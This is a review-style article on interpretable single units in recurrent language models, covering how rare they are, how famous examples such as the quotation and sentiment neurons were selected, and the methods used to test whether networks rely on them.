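# Interpretable units in recurrent networks: how rare they are, how they were chosen, and whether the network relies on them

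## Recurrent networks and the units that became famous

An interpretable unit in a recurrent neural network is a single number in the network's internal state that rises and falls with one property of the text that a person can name, such as being inside a quotation. Recurrent networks were the usual neural models of language before they were replaced by the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups reported such units in recurrent networks trained only to predict text. The best-known units tracked quotation marks, the length of a line, the sentiment of a product review, and whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. It remained unclear how typical these units were and how much the networks relied on them.

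A recurrent language model reads text one symbol at a time, where a symbol may be a word, a character or a byte. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its state, then uses the state to compute a probability for every possible next symbol. Training adjusts the model's weights to slightly raise the probability of the symbol that actually came next, without using any labels for quotations or sentiment.

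Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the word "hello" to show why the state matters. After the first "l" the network should predict another "l", and after the second it should predict "o". Since the input is the same both times, the network can only tell the two positions apart by its state.

The simplest recurrent network computes its new state as `h_t = tanh(W_hh h_(t−1) + W_xh x_t)`, where `x_t` encodes the current symbol, the two `W` matrices hold the learned weights, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. These networks are hard to train on long texts because the error signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 to ease this problem, and nearly all the famous units come from LSTMs or close variants.

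### The LSTM update

An LSTM layer keeps two vectors of the same length. The cell state `c` is its internal memory. The hidden state `h` is a gated version of that memory, which the layer passes on to the next layer and to its own next step. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the update in the standard way. From the current input and the previous hidden state the layer computes an input gate `i`, a forget gate `f` and an output gate `o`, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate `g`, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Then:

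`c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t`

`h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)`

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the seventh entry of the forget gate acts only on the seventh entry of the memory. A forget gate entry close to 1 keeps the old value, and one close to 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into `h`. A unit is one coordinate, such as the seventh, and "cell" and "neuron" usually mean the same thing in this literature.

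If we repeatedly substitute the first equation into itself, each coordinate of the memory becomes a weighted sum of all its past candidates. The candidate from step `j` is weighted by `i_j` times the product of all later forget-gate values, so each unit has its own weighting of the past. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, built networks based on this view and found that the gating alone did as well as a full LSTM in most settings.

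A worked example shows how one unit can store the fact that a quotation is open. Suppose the text uses the same straight mark to open and to close, and let the unit hold +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside. On any ordinary character, set `f` = 1 and `i` = 0, so that the value carries over. On a quotation mark, set `f` = 0 and `i` = 1, so that the candidate replaces the old value. Let the candidate be tanh(−4h), where `h` is the unit's own previous hidden value; the replacement then always has the opposite sign. With the output gate at 1, the last letter of "so", the quoted word "Hi" and a space give these values:

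| Character read | f | i | g | c | h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o | 1 | 0 | | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| " | 0 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| H | 1 | 0 | | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| i | 1 | 0 | | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| " | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| space | 1 | 0 | | −1.00 | −0.76 |

The candidate entries are blank where `i` is 0 because the candidate has no effect there. A positive weight from this unit to the quotation mark in the output layer would then make a closing mark more likely while a quotation is open.

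Real gates only approach 0 and 1, and the remaining gap strongly affects how long a cell can hold a value. A forget gate fixed at 0.99 leaves about 10% of the stored value after 230 characters, while one at 0.999 leaves about 79%. Karpathy and colleagues showed a quotation cell that held its value over roughly 230 characters, although training carried the error signal back over only 100. They guessed that the cell had formed on shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. They also measured gates across the network and found several units whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes those units near-perfect accumulators.

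Karpathy and colleagues already knew that an LSTM can do this, and called writing such weights by hand "a simple exercise". They wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text would produce anything similar, since the approximations in training might have prevented it.

### Why single coordinates have a special status

Looking at units one by one makes sense only if the axes of the state differ in some way from other directions in the same space. In a purely linear network, they do not. Such a network has state `h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t` and output `C h_t`. For any invertible matrix `M`, a second network with weights `MAM⁻¹`, `MB` and `CM⁻¹` has state `Mh_t` and gives identical outputs on every text, but each of its coordinates may look different. Any interpretation of a single coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

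In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. An LSTM has two such features, the gates and the tanh. If we change the axes of its memory with a matrix `M`, the forgetting step becomes `M diag(f) M⁻¹`, where `diag(f)` is the matrix with the gate values on its diagonal. This product generally mixes coordinates, which gates that act on each coordinate separately cannot do. The exceptions are matrices `M` that only reorder or rescale the units, and the tanh rules out any rescaling except a change of sign.

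For simpler recurrent networks with an elementwise activation function, Albertini and Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* that, under weak conditions, a network's input-output behaviour determines its weights, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs.

There is also experimental evidence, though from small image networks, that the activation function can cause activity to align with particular axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input, with activation functions that acted along a deliberately unusual set of axes. After training, the activity clustered around those axes and showed no alignment with the ordinary coordinates. There were no such clusters before training.

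The training algorithm may be another cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a part of the transformer where the architecture gives no reason to expect special coordinates, and still found some with extreme values. They tentatively attributed these values to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

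None of this guarantees that a unit will be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable, and add that even with one, features often don't line up with the axes. For example, let `u` be 1 inside a quotation and `v` be 1 inside brackets, with both 0 otherwise. These features line up with the axes in a network that stores `u` and `v` in two units, but not in one that stores `u + v` and `u − v`.

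| Position in the text | u | v | u + v | u − v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Quotation only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brackets only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed pair holds exactly the same information as `u` and `v`. Half the sum of its two units is `u`, half the difference is `v`, and a later layer can compute either with a single set of weights. But the unit `u + v` is 1 both in quotations without brackets and in brackets without quotations, and the unit `u − v` is 0 both inside a quotation and brackets together and outside both, so neither unit has a short description in terms of one property.

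The gates do make the mixed pair harder to maintain. When a quotation closes, the clean network can shut the forget gate of `u` and leave `v` alone. In the mixed network, shutting a forget gate would also erase bracket information, so both units have to subtract 1 from whatever they hold, and any small error stays in the memory. This is a reason to expect some pressure towards clean units in LSTMs, but we can't determine from the algebra how strong that pressure is in practice.

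A unit like `u + v`, which responds to several unrelated properties, is polysemantic; a unit that responds to one is monosemantic. The mixed pair is polysemantic even though it has only two properties in two dimensions, so it doesn't need the common explanation of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a similar example in which mixing is useful. A small network can approximate the product of `x` and `y` by computing the squares of `x + y` and `x − y` and taking a quarter of their difference. Its units look muddled to anyone who expects one for each input, but sums and differences are arguably the natural quantities for that calculation.

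### The celebrated units

Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. In the novel they found a line-length cell, which starts high after each line break and decays with every character. This signal is useful because the lines break about every 70 characters. Other cells switched on inside quotations, code comments, or the brackets after an "if".

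Karpathy's blog post went viral, according to *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025). It also described units from a network trained on Wikipedia. One was active only inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link, and turned on only after the second opening bracket.

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the sentiment neuron in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, byte by byte, and found that the value of one unit separated positive from negative reviews.

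Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) described the number units in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. In a word-level network with 1,300 units, they found one unit that kept track of a singular subject and another that kept track of a plural subject until the verb, even with other words in between, as in "the boy near the cars greets".

### From a striking unit to a claim about the network

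Each of these reports shows that a particular unit exists. The claims that such units make up most of a network and that the network relies on them each need their own evidence.

The base rate of interpretable units is the share of all units in a network that meet a stated criterion. A handful of pictures is not enough to estimate it. Karpathy put the share at about 5% and described the hidden state as a whole as "largely distributed".

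How the published units were chosen affects what they can tell us about the rest. Karpathy showed four that he had "found and thought were interesting or interpretable (many also aren't)". Radford and colleagues chose theirs by checking which units contributed most to a sentiment classifier, and Lakretz and colleagues by switching off each unit in turn and looking for unusual damage. Searching for the most readable unit, the most predictive one or the one whose removal does the most damage will find an extreme case each time, and these may be different units.

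Lakretz and colleagues distinguish local, sparse and distributed codes by the fraction of units involved. A local code uses one unit, a sparse code uses a few, and a distributed code uses a pattern over many. The classification can depend on scale. Hinton (1986) proposed representations that are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures, for example, would have separate modules, but different images would be different patterns of activity over the same module. A network could likewise have a unit that cleanly tracks quotations and still represent nearly everything else in a distributed way.

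To judge whether a network uses a unit, we need to distinguish decodability from causal importance. Decodability is how well a separate classifier can read a property from activity in the network. Causal importance is how much the network's own behaviour changes when someone alters the unit. Researchers usually test this by ablating the unit, which means fixing its activity at zero or another constant and measuring what the network then gets wrong.

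*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines how the hidden units of a feedforward network with one hidden layer can change while the network's function stays exactly the same. A broad class of these changes can be broken down into adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or undoing those steps.

Two of these constructions also apply to the quotation example. In the first, an LSTM is given an extra unit that tracks quotations perfectly but whose outgoing weights are all zero. A classifier can read the property from this unit without error, but ablating the unit changes no prediction. In the second, a quotation unit that the network relies on is replaced with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Removing one copy removes only half the signal, so the predictions may barely change,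 even though the network depends on the property as much as before.

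## Counting interpretable units by inspection

The most direct way to estimate the base rate of interpretable units is to look through a network's units and count the ones that can be interpreted. Few researchers did this for recurrent networks. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) pointed out that most analyses of language networks at the time studied the whole vector and neglected its individual dimensions. The existing counts come from different networks and use different criteria.

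### Karpathy's 5%

The best-known figure is 5% of cells, from Karpathy's blog post of May 2015. Karpathy wrote that these cells had learned "quite interesting and interpretable algorithms" and that "a large portion" of cells did nothing interpretable. Several networks in the post had 512 units per layer, and 5% of one such layer would be about 26 units. In a three-layer network of that width, like the one Karpathy trained on Shakespeare, it would be about 77 of 1,536.

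Karpathy did not explain the count behind this figure, so we don't know which network it came from, how many cells Karpathy examined, or what counted as interpretable. The figure's precision depends heavily on the number of cells. Five interpretable cells in a random sample of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%, or 11 to 57 cells in a 512-unit layer, while examining the full layer would leave no sampling error. The word "about" suggests an impression more than a tally, and Karpathy called the post's conclusions about individual cells "slightly hand-wavy".

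It is also unclear what counted as interpretable. One cell in the post changed roughly linearly from the start of a Wikipedia link to its end, and the network might use this to track its position in the link. Another did very little except switch off sharply after the first "w" of "www". Both can be described briefly, but a strict reader might not call the second an algorithm. If there were many such borderline cells, the rate of interpretable cells could easily double or halve depending on the reader.

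The research paper that followed gives no rate for interpretable cells. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that "multiple interpretable cells do in fact exist" and presented "several examples" from their best networks. The wording is the same in the November 2015 version and the 2016 workshop version.

We can't recover a rate by counting their pictures either, because they gave layer widths only for the one-layer networks. They made the layers of deeper networks narrower to keep the total number of weights about the same. This implies roughly 240 units per layer, or about 720 in all, for their best LSTM on *War and Peace*, which had three layers.

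Karpathy and colleagues did measure how the gates of every unit behaved. They found some near-perfect accumulators but no unit whose forget gate stayed below 0.1 almost all the time, so no unit simply discarded its past at each step. Gates in the first layer spent much less time near 0 or 1 than gates in the higher layers, and the researchers could not explain why. These statistics cover every unit and use a fixed criterion, but they describe how a unit stores a value, not what the value means.

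The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) repeats the caveat that most units in the character-level work were hard to interpret. That caveat appears in the blog post about the work but not in the original paper.

### A full reading of one network

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, inspected every unit of a small character-level LSTM of the kind in Karpathy's post. The network had a single layer of 256 units and was trained on about 7 million characters of English Wikipedia. They fed the training text back through it and recorded, for each unit, the five inputs that produced the strongest activations, positive or negative. About 40 units (16%) had patterns that looked meaningful "with the human eye".

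They took this method from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016), which had adapted it from research on image networks.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez discussed three of the 40 units. One peaked at closing punctuation, and its five strongest triggers all came straight after a year, as in "in 1921." Another peaked where an ending such as "-ion" was likely to follow, for example after "the concentra". The third, which they called the word unit, peaked at the ends of words and at the ends of shorter words inside longer ones, such as "it" in "its" or "according" in "accordingly".

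Such a unit might only be predicting the next space, so they checked. Across the training text, the correlation between the unit's activation and the network's probability for a space was only 0.08. In a sample sentence, the unit also did not peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows. They concluded that it more plausibly signals the end of a familiar string. They reported no comparable check for the other units, so the count of 40 rests mostly on first impressions.

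Kementchedjhieva and Lopez inspected all 256 units, so their count has no sampling error for this network, but it could still be wrong because of the judge or the criterion. They did not define "meaningful", and they reported neither a second judge nor a control, such as lists of contexts drawn at random. People easily see patterns in five short strings. If only 16 units really followed a describable pattern, and the reader saw a spurious one in a tenth of the other 240 lists, the count would still be 40.

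The method can also miss units. A quotation unit may reach its highest values on ordinary letters deep inside a quotation, and a reader can't tell what five such letters have in common without seeing the opening quotation mark. The paper prints at most 13 characters before each trigger, but the quotation cell in the earlier work held its value for about 230 characters. If the judges saw no more context than the paper prints, they could have missed the kind of unit that made Karpathy's post famous.

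A full reading of one network also doesn't show how much the rate varies between networks. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez called themselves "lucky" to have found such an interpretable model, and cited evidence that a different random starting point can lead an otherwise identical network to process text very differently. Luck probably doesn't explain the word unit, because other groups found similar units in other networks. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, had already reported units that responded to the space character in English, Indonesian and Czech networks. But nobody has checked whether the other 39 or so units would also appear in other networks.

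### How the criterion changes the count

Researchers can count interpretable units without a human judge by choosing a property in advance and computing how closely each unit follows it. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, did this for word boundaries. They trained character-level networks on English, German and Italian text with all the spaces removed, so that a unit could not track word boundaries simply by predicting spaces. They then sampled 10,000 positions, half at the ends of words, and computed the correlation between each hidden unit's activation and a variable equal to 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere.

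Very few units had a high correlation. The best LSTM unit reached 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. The best units in simple recurrent networks, which lack gates, reached only 0.40 to 0.46. In an early version of the analysis, Hahn and Baroni missed all of these units because they had set an arbitrary minimum correlation of 0.70. After a reviewer encouraged them to look further, the count rose from zero to at least one per language in the same networks.

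These correlations are modest. At 0.58, the unit's value accounts for about a third of the variance in the word-end variable. Some of the shortfall arises because the units track something slightly different from word ends. The English unit marked a boundary between "co-" and "produced". The German unit divided "Hauptaufgabe" ("main task") into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe", and the Italian unit did not peak inside the fixed phrase "in seguito a" ("following"). These all count as errors in a correlation with word ends, though a person reading the activations would probably find them sensible. A test with a fixed label will undercount units whose property differs slightly from that label. A human reader will accept more of these units, but also more false positives.

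Qian and colleagues used networks with only 64 units per layer, few enough to inspect every one. In their language models, they found units that responded mainly to determiners, pronouns, prepositions or auxiliary verbs. One unit in the English model responded strongly to "a" even after they shuffled the words of the sentence. Another responded to prepositions, except those that formed a phrase with the preceding verb. They noted that not all units had an interpretable pattern, but did not say how many did.

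They then trained a network of the same size to classify the sentiment of sentences, drew the same kind of picture for each of its 64 hidden units, and read the pictures one by one. None of the units responded strongly to function words. Papers rarely report a result that covers every unit, as this one does, although it covers only one kind of property. The units tended to respond to the sentiment of words instead, so the rate of interpretable units would have been zero only for a reader looking for grammar.

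Kádár and colleagues also described individual units without counting them. Both halves of their network read image captions, but one predicted the next word and the other predicted features of the picture. A unit in the next-word half responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving", and one in the picture half responded to home electronics.

They did compute one statistic over all the units, mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the context. They compared the median across units in each half. The next-word half scored higher relative to the picture half when the context consisted of grammatical relations than when it consisted of words. A few striking units can't produce a difference in medians, so this is evidence about typical units. But a unit can carry information about grammar without anyone being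 able to describe what it does, so we can't infer from this result what fraction of units are interpretable.

A looser criterion can make every unit interpretable. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents a visual tool that explains each unit with a list of words. For each word, the tool averages the change in the unit's value every time the network reads that word, then lists the words with the largest average changes. Every unit gets a list, whether or not its words have anything in common.

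Ming and colleagues found a many-to-many relation between units and words. Reading a word generally changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, for instance, two units responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs. They therefore grouped units and words into matching clusters, ten in this case, rather than trying to sort units into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. Some of the word clusters were easy to recognise, such as prepositions or modal verbs like "would" and "could".

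This is good evidence that information about individual words is spread over many units. It is weaker evidence about units that track context, because averaging can hide them. The memory of the ideal quotation unit in the worked example above changes by +2 when a straight mark opens a quotation, by −2 when the same mark closes one, and by 0 at every other character. Its average response to the quotation mark is therefore zero, the same as to every other character, so a perfectly clean unit would appear to do nothing.

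### A map of timescales

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured how long each unit's activity depends on earlier text, which requires neither a label nor a human reader. They studied the word-level LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, and focused on the 650 units of its upper layer.

Chien and colleagues took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each one at a comma followed by "and". The network read the second part of each sentence once after its true beginning and again after each of 30 unrelated passages. The second part was the same every time, so any difference in a unit's activity had to come from its memory of what came before. The researchers averaged this difference at each word, fitted a smooth falling curve, and defined the unit's timescale as the number of words the difference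 took to fall by half. For example, if a unit's average difference falls from 0.4 at the start of the second part to 0.2 eight words later, its timescale is eight words.

They dropped 15 units, one because the curve did not fit and 14 because the difference was absent at the start or grew afterwards. Of the remaining 635, about 70% (roughly 445 units) had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% (roughly 83 units) had timescales over 7 words.

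The timescales were fairly stable. Those measured on Wikipedia sentences correlated at 0.82 with those from the novel, and those measured by splitting sentences at the fifteenth word correlated at 0.83 with those from the usual split at the conjunction. But when the split fell at a full stop, most units had timescales near zero. The LSTM largely cleared its context at the end of a sentence, so a unit's timescale also depends on the text.

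Chien and colleagues also mapped the timescales of units in the top layer of a character-level LSTM that Hahn and Baroni had trained. Of the 1,012 units, more than 63% had timescales under 3 characters and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. Long timescales were similarly rare in preliminary tests on two more word-level networks, one with simpler gating and one with only 100 units per layer.

This kind of map can reveal units that someone reading top activations would miss. The singular and plural units both had timescales of about 3 words and ranked 129th out of 635, so over a hundred units in the same layer retained earlier text for longer than these two, which were well known for retaining it. Almost all of the units with long timescales have no known function. A reader might well have classed them as noise, but the map shows that they retain something from earlier text.

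A long timescale does not make a unit interpretable, though. A unit that responds only to determiners can be interpretable even if it retains nothing by the next word, while a unit that mixes quotations with brackets can hold that mixture for a whole paragraph. The 13% should not be treated as an upper limit on units that track a property over long distances, because the number units can carry a subject's number across many words and still scored only about 3. They probably scored low because the text after "and" often starts a new clause with its own subject, so the old number is no longer needed.

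### Comparing the figures

| Source | Units examined | What counted | Judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy | Character-level LSTM, number not stated | Having learned an "interpretable" algorithm | One reader | About 5% |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | All 256 in a character-level LSTM | Five strongest triggers look meaningful | By eye, number of readers not stated | About 40 (16%) |
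| Qian and colleagues | All 64 hidden units in a sentiment LSTM | Strong response to function words | By eye, number of readers not stated | 0 |
| Hahn and Baroni | Every hidden unit in character-level LSTMs for three languages | Correlation with word ends of at least 0.70 | Calculation | 0 |
| Chien and colleagues | 635 of 650 in the upper layer of a word-level LSTM | Timescale over 7 words | Calculation | About 13% |
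| Chien and colleagues | 1,012 of 1,024 in the top layer of a character-level LSTM | Timescale over 10 characters | Calculation | Under 15% |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the rows measure different things. Each of the two zeros covers a single property, so testing more properties could only raise it. The timescale figures include units that nobody can describe and leave out cleanly interpretable units with short memories. These figures also come from the highest layer of each network, which Chien and colleagues chose because it retained context longest, so the share for a whole network is probably lower.

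The first two rows are the closest to comparable, because both concern character-level LSTMs and both depend on a person finding a unit meaningful, yet one rate is three times the other. The later study may have used a looser standard, since five similar triggers are easier to find than a cell that has learned an algorithm. Layer size may also matter. If English text offered about 30 properties worth a unit each, those units would make up 12% of a 256-unit layer but only 6% of a 512-unit layer. None of these groups separated the two explanations by having the same readers apply one written standard to networks of several sizes, each trained from several random starting points.

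By either rate, readers could find no description for at least five in six units. Some of those units may have had a description that readers missed, as would happen with the quotation unit whose average response is zero.

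## How selection makes rare units look typical

Most units are hard to describe, but nearly every unit discussed in the famous reports has a clear description, because researchers select what readers see. They choose the network, the property to look for, the unit and the passage of text that shows the unit's behavior.

### From many networks to a few pictures

Karpathy and colleagues reported test results for 66 recurrent networks, which differed in type, depth, size and training text. They trained the networks on a novel and the Linux source code instead of the usual benchmark texts, and code is full of brackets, comments and indentation that a cell could usefully track. Twenty-four of the networks were LSTMs, and the pictured cells came from what they called "our best" LSTMs on each text. They did not say whether the weaker LSTMs had similar cells.

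Karpathy's blog post says that the coloured text shows "a randomly chosen neuron", then in the same paragraph introduces four neurons picked for being interesting. A reader who remembered only the first phrase would conclude that four out of four random neurons were interpretable.

Radford and colleagues selected in more steps. They trained on Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. They considered many architectures and settings, but compared them by how well small versions predicted text, which shouldn't favour readable units. They then fitted classifiers with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which made the sentiment neuron stand out. To show how it behaves, they drew six film reviews at random from 100 "high contrast" ones. That set presumably left out most lukewarm or mixed reviews, on which the unit's response might look less clear. They also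 published a histogram of the unit's final value on IMDb film reviews. It has two well-separated peaks, which can't be explained by the choice of those six reviews.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez likewise described the three units they discussed as among "the more interesting" of those that looked meaningful.

Papers also sometimes claimed more than their evidence supported. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that their networks learn "often interpretable" long-range interactions, but they gave no rate. Radford and colleagues wrote in their abstract of "disentangled features corresponding to high-level concepts", but they named only one unit.

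There is little evidence that later writers made this problem worse by dropping the caveats. The survey by Du and colleagues kept the main one. Summaries do lose detail, though. For example, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticised this literature for relying on intuition, but said the sentiment neuron's network was trained to predict words, when it was trained to predict bytes.

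### What one example can prove

This selection is reasonable if the claim is only that such units exist, which is what Karpathy and colleagues set out to show. One clear cell is enough for that, and it makes sense to search the best networks for the clearest case. A random sample could easily miss the interpretable units. If 5% of units are interpretable, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

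Leavitt and Morcos class "we should find feature-selective neurons" as a weak hypothesis. They argue that showing something exists usually explains little, unless there is enough context or strong prior evidence that it doesn't exist. In 2015 it was at least an open question whether ordinary training would produce such cells, so finding the first quotation cell was more informative than finding a tenth would be.

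A striking picture of a neuron's activity encourages three assumptions. The first is that the neuron usually behaves as the picture shows, which is doubtful if someone chose the passage. The second is that the neuron is typical of the neurons in the network, which is doubtful if someone chose the neuron. The third is that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, which we can test only by altering the network.

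Leavitt and Morcos also ask how many selective neurons we should expect by chance. We can work out a similar baseline for the best unit in a large network.

### How well the best unit would do by chance

Suppose that none of the 4,096 units in a network like Radford and colleagues' is related to sentiment. We measure every unit on `n` reviews, compute its correlation with the positive or negative label, and keep the largest absolute correlation. If the units are independent and normally distributed, and the reviews are independent of one another, each correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about `1/√n`. The largest of the 4,096 is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the best unit has an absolute correlation of about `3.8/√n`.

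This formula overestimates for small samples, so the table uses the exact distribution. The last column gives the share of reviews that the most accurate unit would classify correctly if half the reviews were positive.

| Reviews | Best correlation among 4,096 irrelevant units | Best share sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 52% |

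Radford and colleagues pictured six reviews, and a perfect score on six is very weak evidence that a unit tracks sentiment. An irrelevant unit has a 1 in 32 chance of sorting all six correctly if we can choose afterwards which sign means "positive", so about 128 of the 4,096 units would do so by chance. The picture does contain more information than six scores, because the colours change from phrase to phrase.

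Chance can't plausibly explain the sentiment neuron's accuracy over thousands of reviews. It sorted about 92% of IMDb reviews correctly, while the best irrelevant unit would get barely more than half right. A wider search wouldn't explain the difference, since trying 100 properties on every unit would raise the 3.8 only to about 4.8. Searching 256 units instead of 4,096 would lower it to about 3.0. Real units are also correlated with one another, which usually lowers the best chance result further. Selection is therefore a reason to doubt that the sentiment neuron is typical, but not that it tracks sentiment.

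Examples are less independent in character-level work, because neighbouring characters share most of their context. Suppose a unit and a property both hold steady for about 230 characters at a time, the length of the long quotation that Karpathy and colleagues showed. A passage of 10,000 characters contains only about 43 such stretches, so the best of 4,096 irrelevant units would have a correlation of roughly 0.5, instead of the 0.04 expected if every character were independent. A slow unit therefore needs testing on many separate passages. This is much less of a problem for the units that Hahn and Baroni found, whose correlations with word ends were as high as 0.69 over 10,000 sampled positions, because word ends come every few characters.

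### A good unit for a property that has no unit of its own

Even a real correlation doesn't show that a property has its own unit. In the most extreme distributed code, sentiment is a weighted sum of all 4,096 units, with random weights. If the units vary independently and by equal amounts, the squares of their correlations with sentiment must add up to 1. A typical unit then has a correlation of about 1/64, or 0.016, and even the best reaches only about 3.8/64, or 0.06.

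The result changes if the units are correlated with each other. Suppose that activity has only 20 dimensions and that every unit, like sentiment, is a random mixture of the same 20 underlying signals. The correlation between a unit and sentiment is then the cosine of the angle between two random directions in a 20-dimensional space. With 4,096 units, at least one will probably have a direction close to that of sentiment. The best unit would have a correlation of about 0.73 and classify about 76% of reviews correctly, even though no unit is dedicated to sentiment.

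The figure of 20 is only an illustration. For the best unit to reach 92% in the same model, activity would have to fill only about six dimensions, which seems too few for a network that predicts text well. The model is rough, since it assumes normally distributed activity, whereas the sentiment neuron's values have two peaks. But it suggests that low dimensionality alone is unlikely to explain the sentiment neuron. It better explains units with moderate scores.

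The scores of the other units can help show whether a property has a single unit of its own. If it did, we would expect one high score and then a gap. In the 20-dimensional example, however, the second-best unit has a correlation of about 0.70, and about 85 units exceed 0.5. A histogram of all the units' scores would show whether there is a gap, but the best score alone does not.

### When a unit's meaning changes with the text

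Choosing passages by how strongly they activate a unit causes a separate problem, because the pattern those passages share can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a transformer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of a pocket or briefcase.

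To find out how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and showed judges sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. Two judges read each set. They knew which collection of text it came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

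| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both judges saw a pattern | Judges disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most of the patterns were real, since judges saw them far more often in top sentences than in random ones. But they depended on the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a readable list of top sentences is no evidence that that neuron's axis has a special role in the network.

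Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection. Unusual sentences contributed to the repetition, and one Quora question ranked among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted after they removed the most unusual 10% of Quora sentences.

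Some neurons kept the same meaning across collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. This was true in all four collections for just under 2% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

These results concern sentence vectors in a transformer, so they don't show that units in recurrent networks change their meaning. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's method is the most vulnerable to the same problem, because they read only the five strongest triggers, all from Wikipedia. Karpathy's pictures are less vulnerable because they colour every character, so they also show where a cell is inactive. The sentiment neuron passed a partial test, since it also worked on film reviews after its network was trained on product reviews.

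### Untrained networks as a control

Another way to check an interpretation is to apply the same method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 4,096 irrelevant units in a network the same way would produce about 205 "significant" units at the usual 5% threshold.

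The paper repeats the demonstration with a BERT whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several combinations of the network's activity had nominally significant correlations with sentiment. These correlations would probably not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

A second experiment in the paper shows a problem that no such correction can fix. The researchers trained classifiers to read sentiment from each layer of trained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about which words are in a sentence, and the words alone reveal much of its sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random copies.

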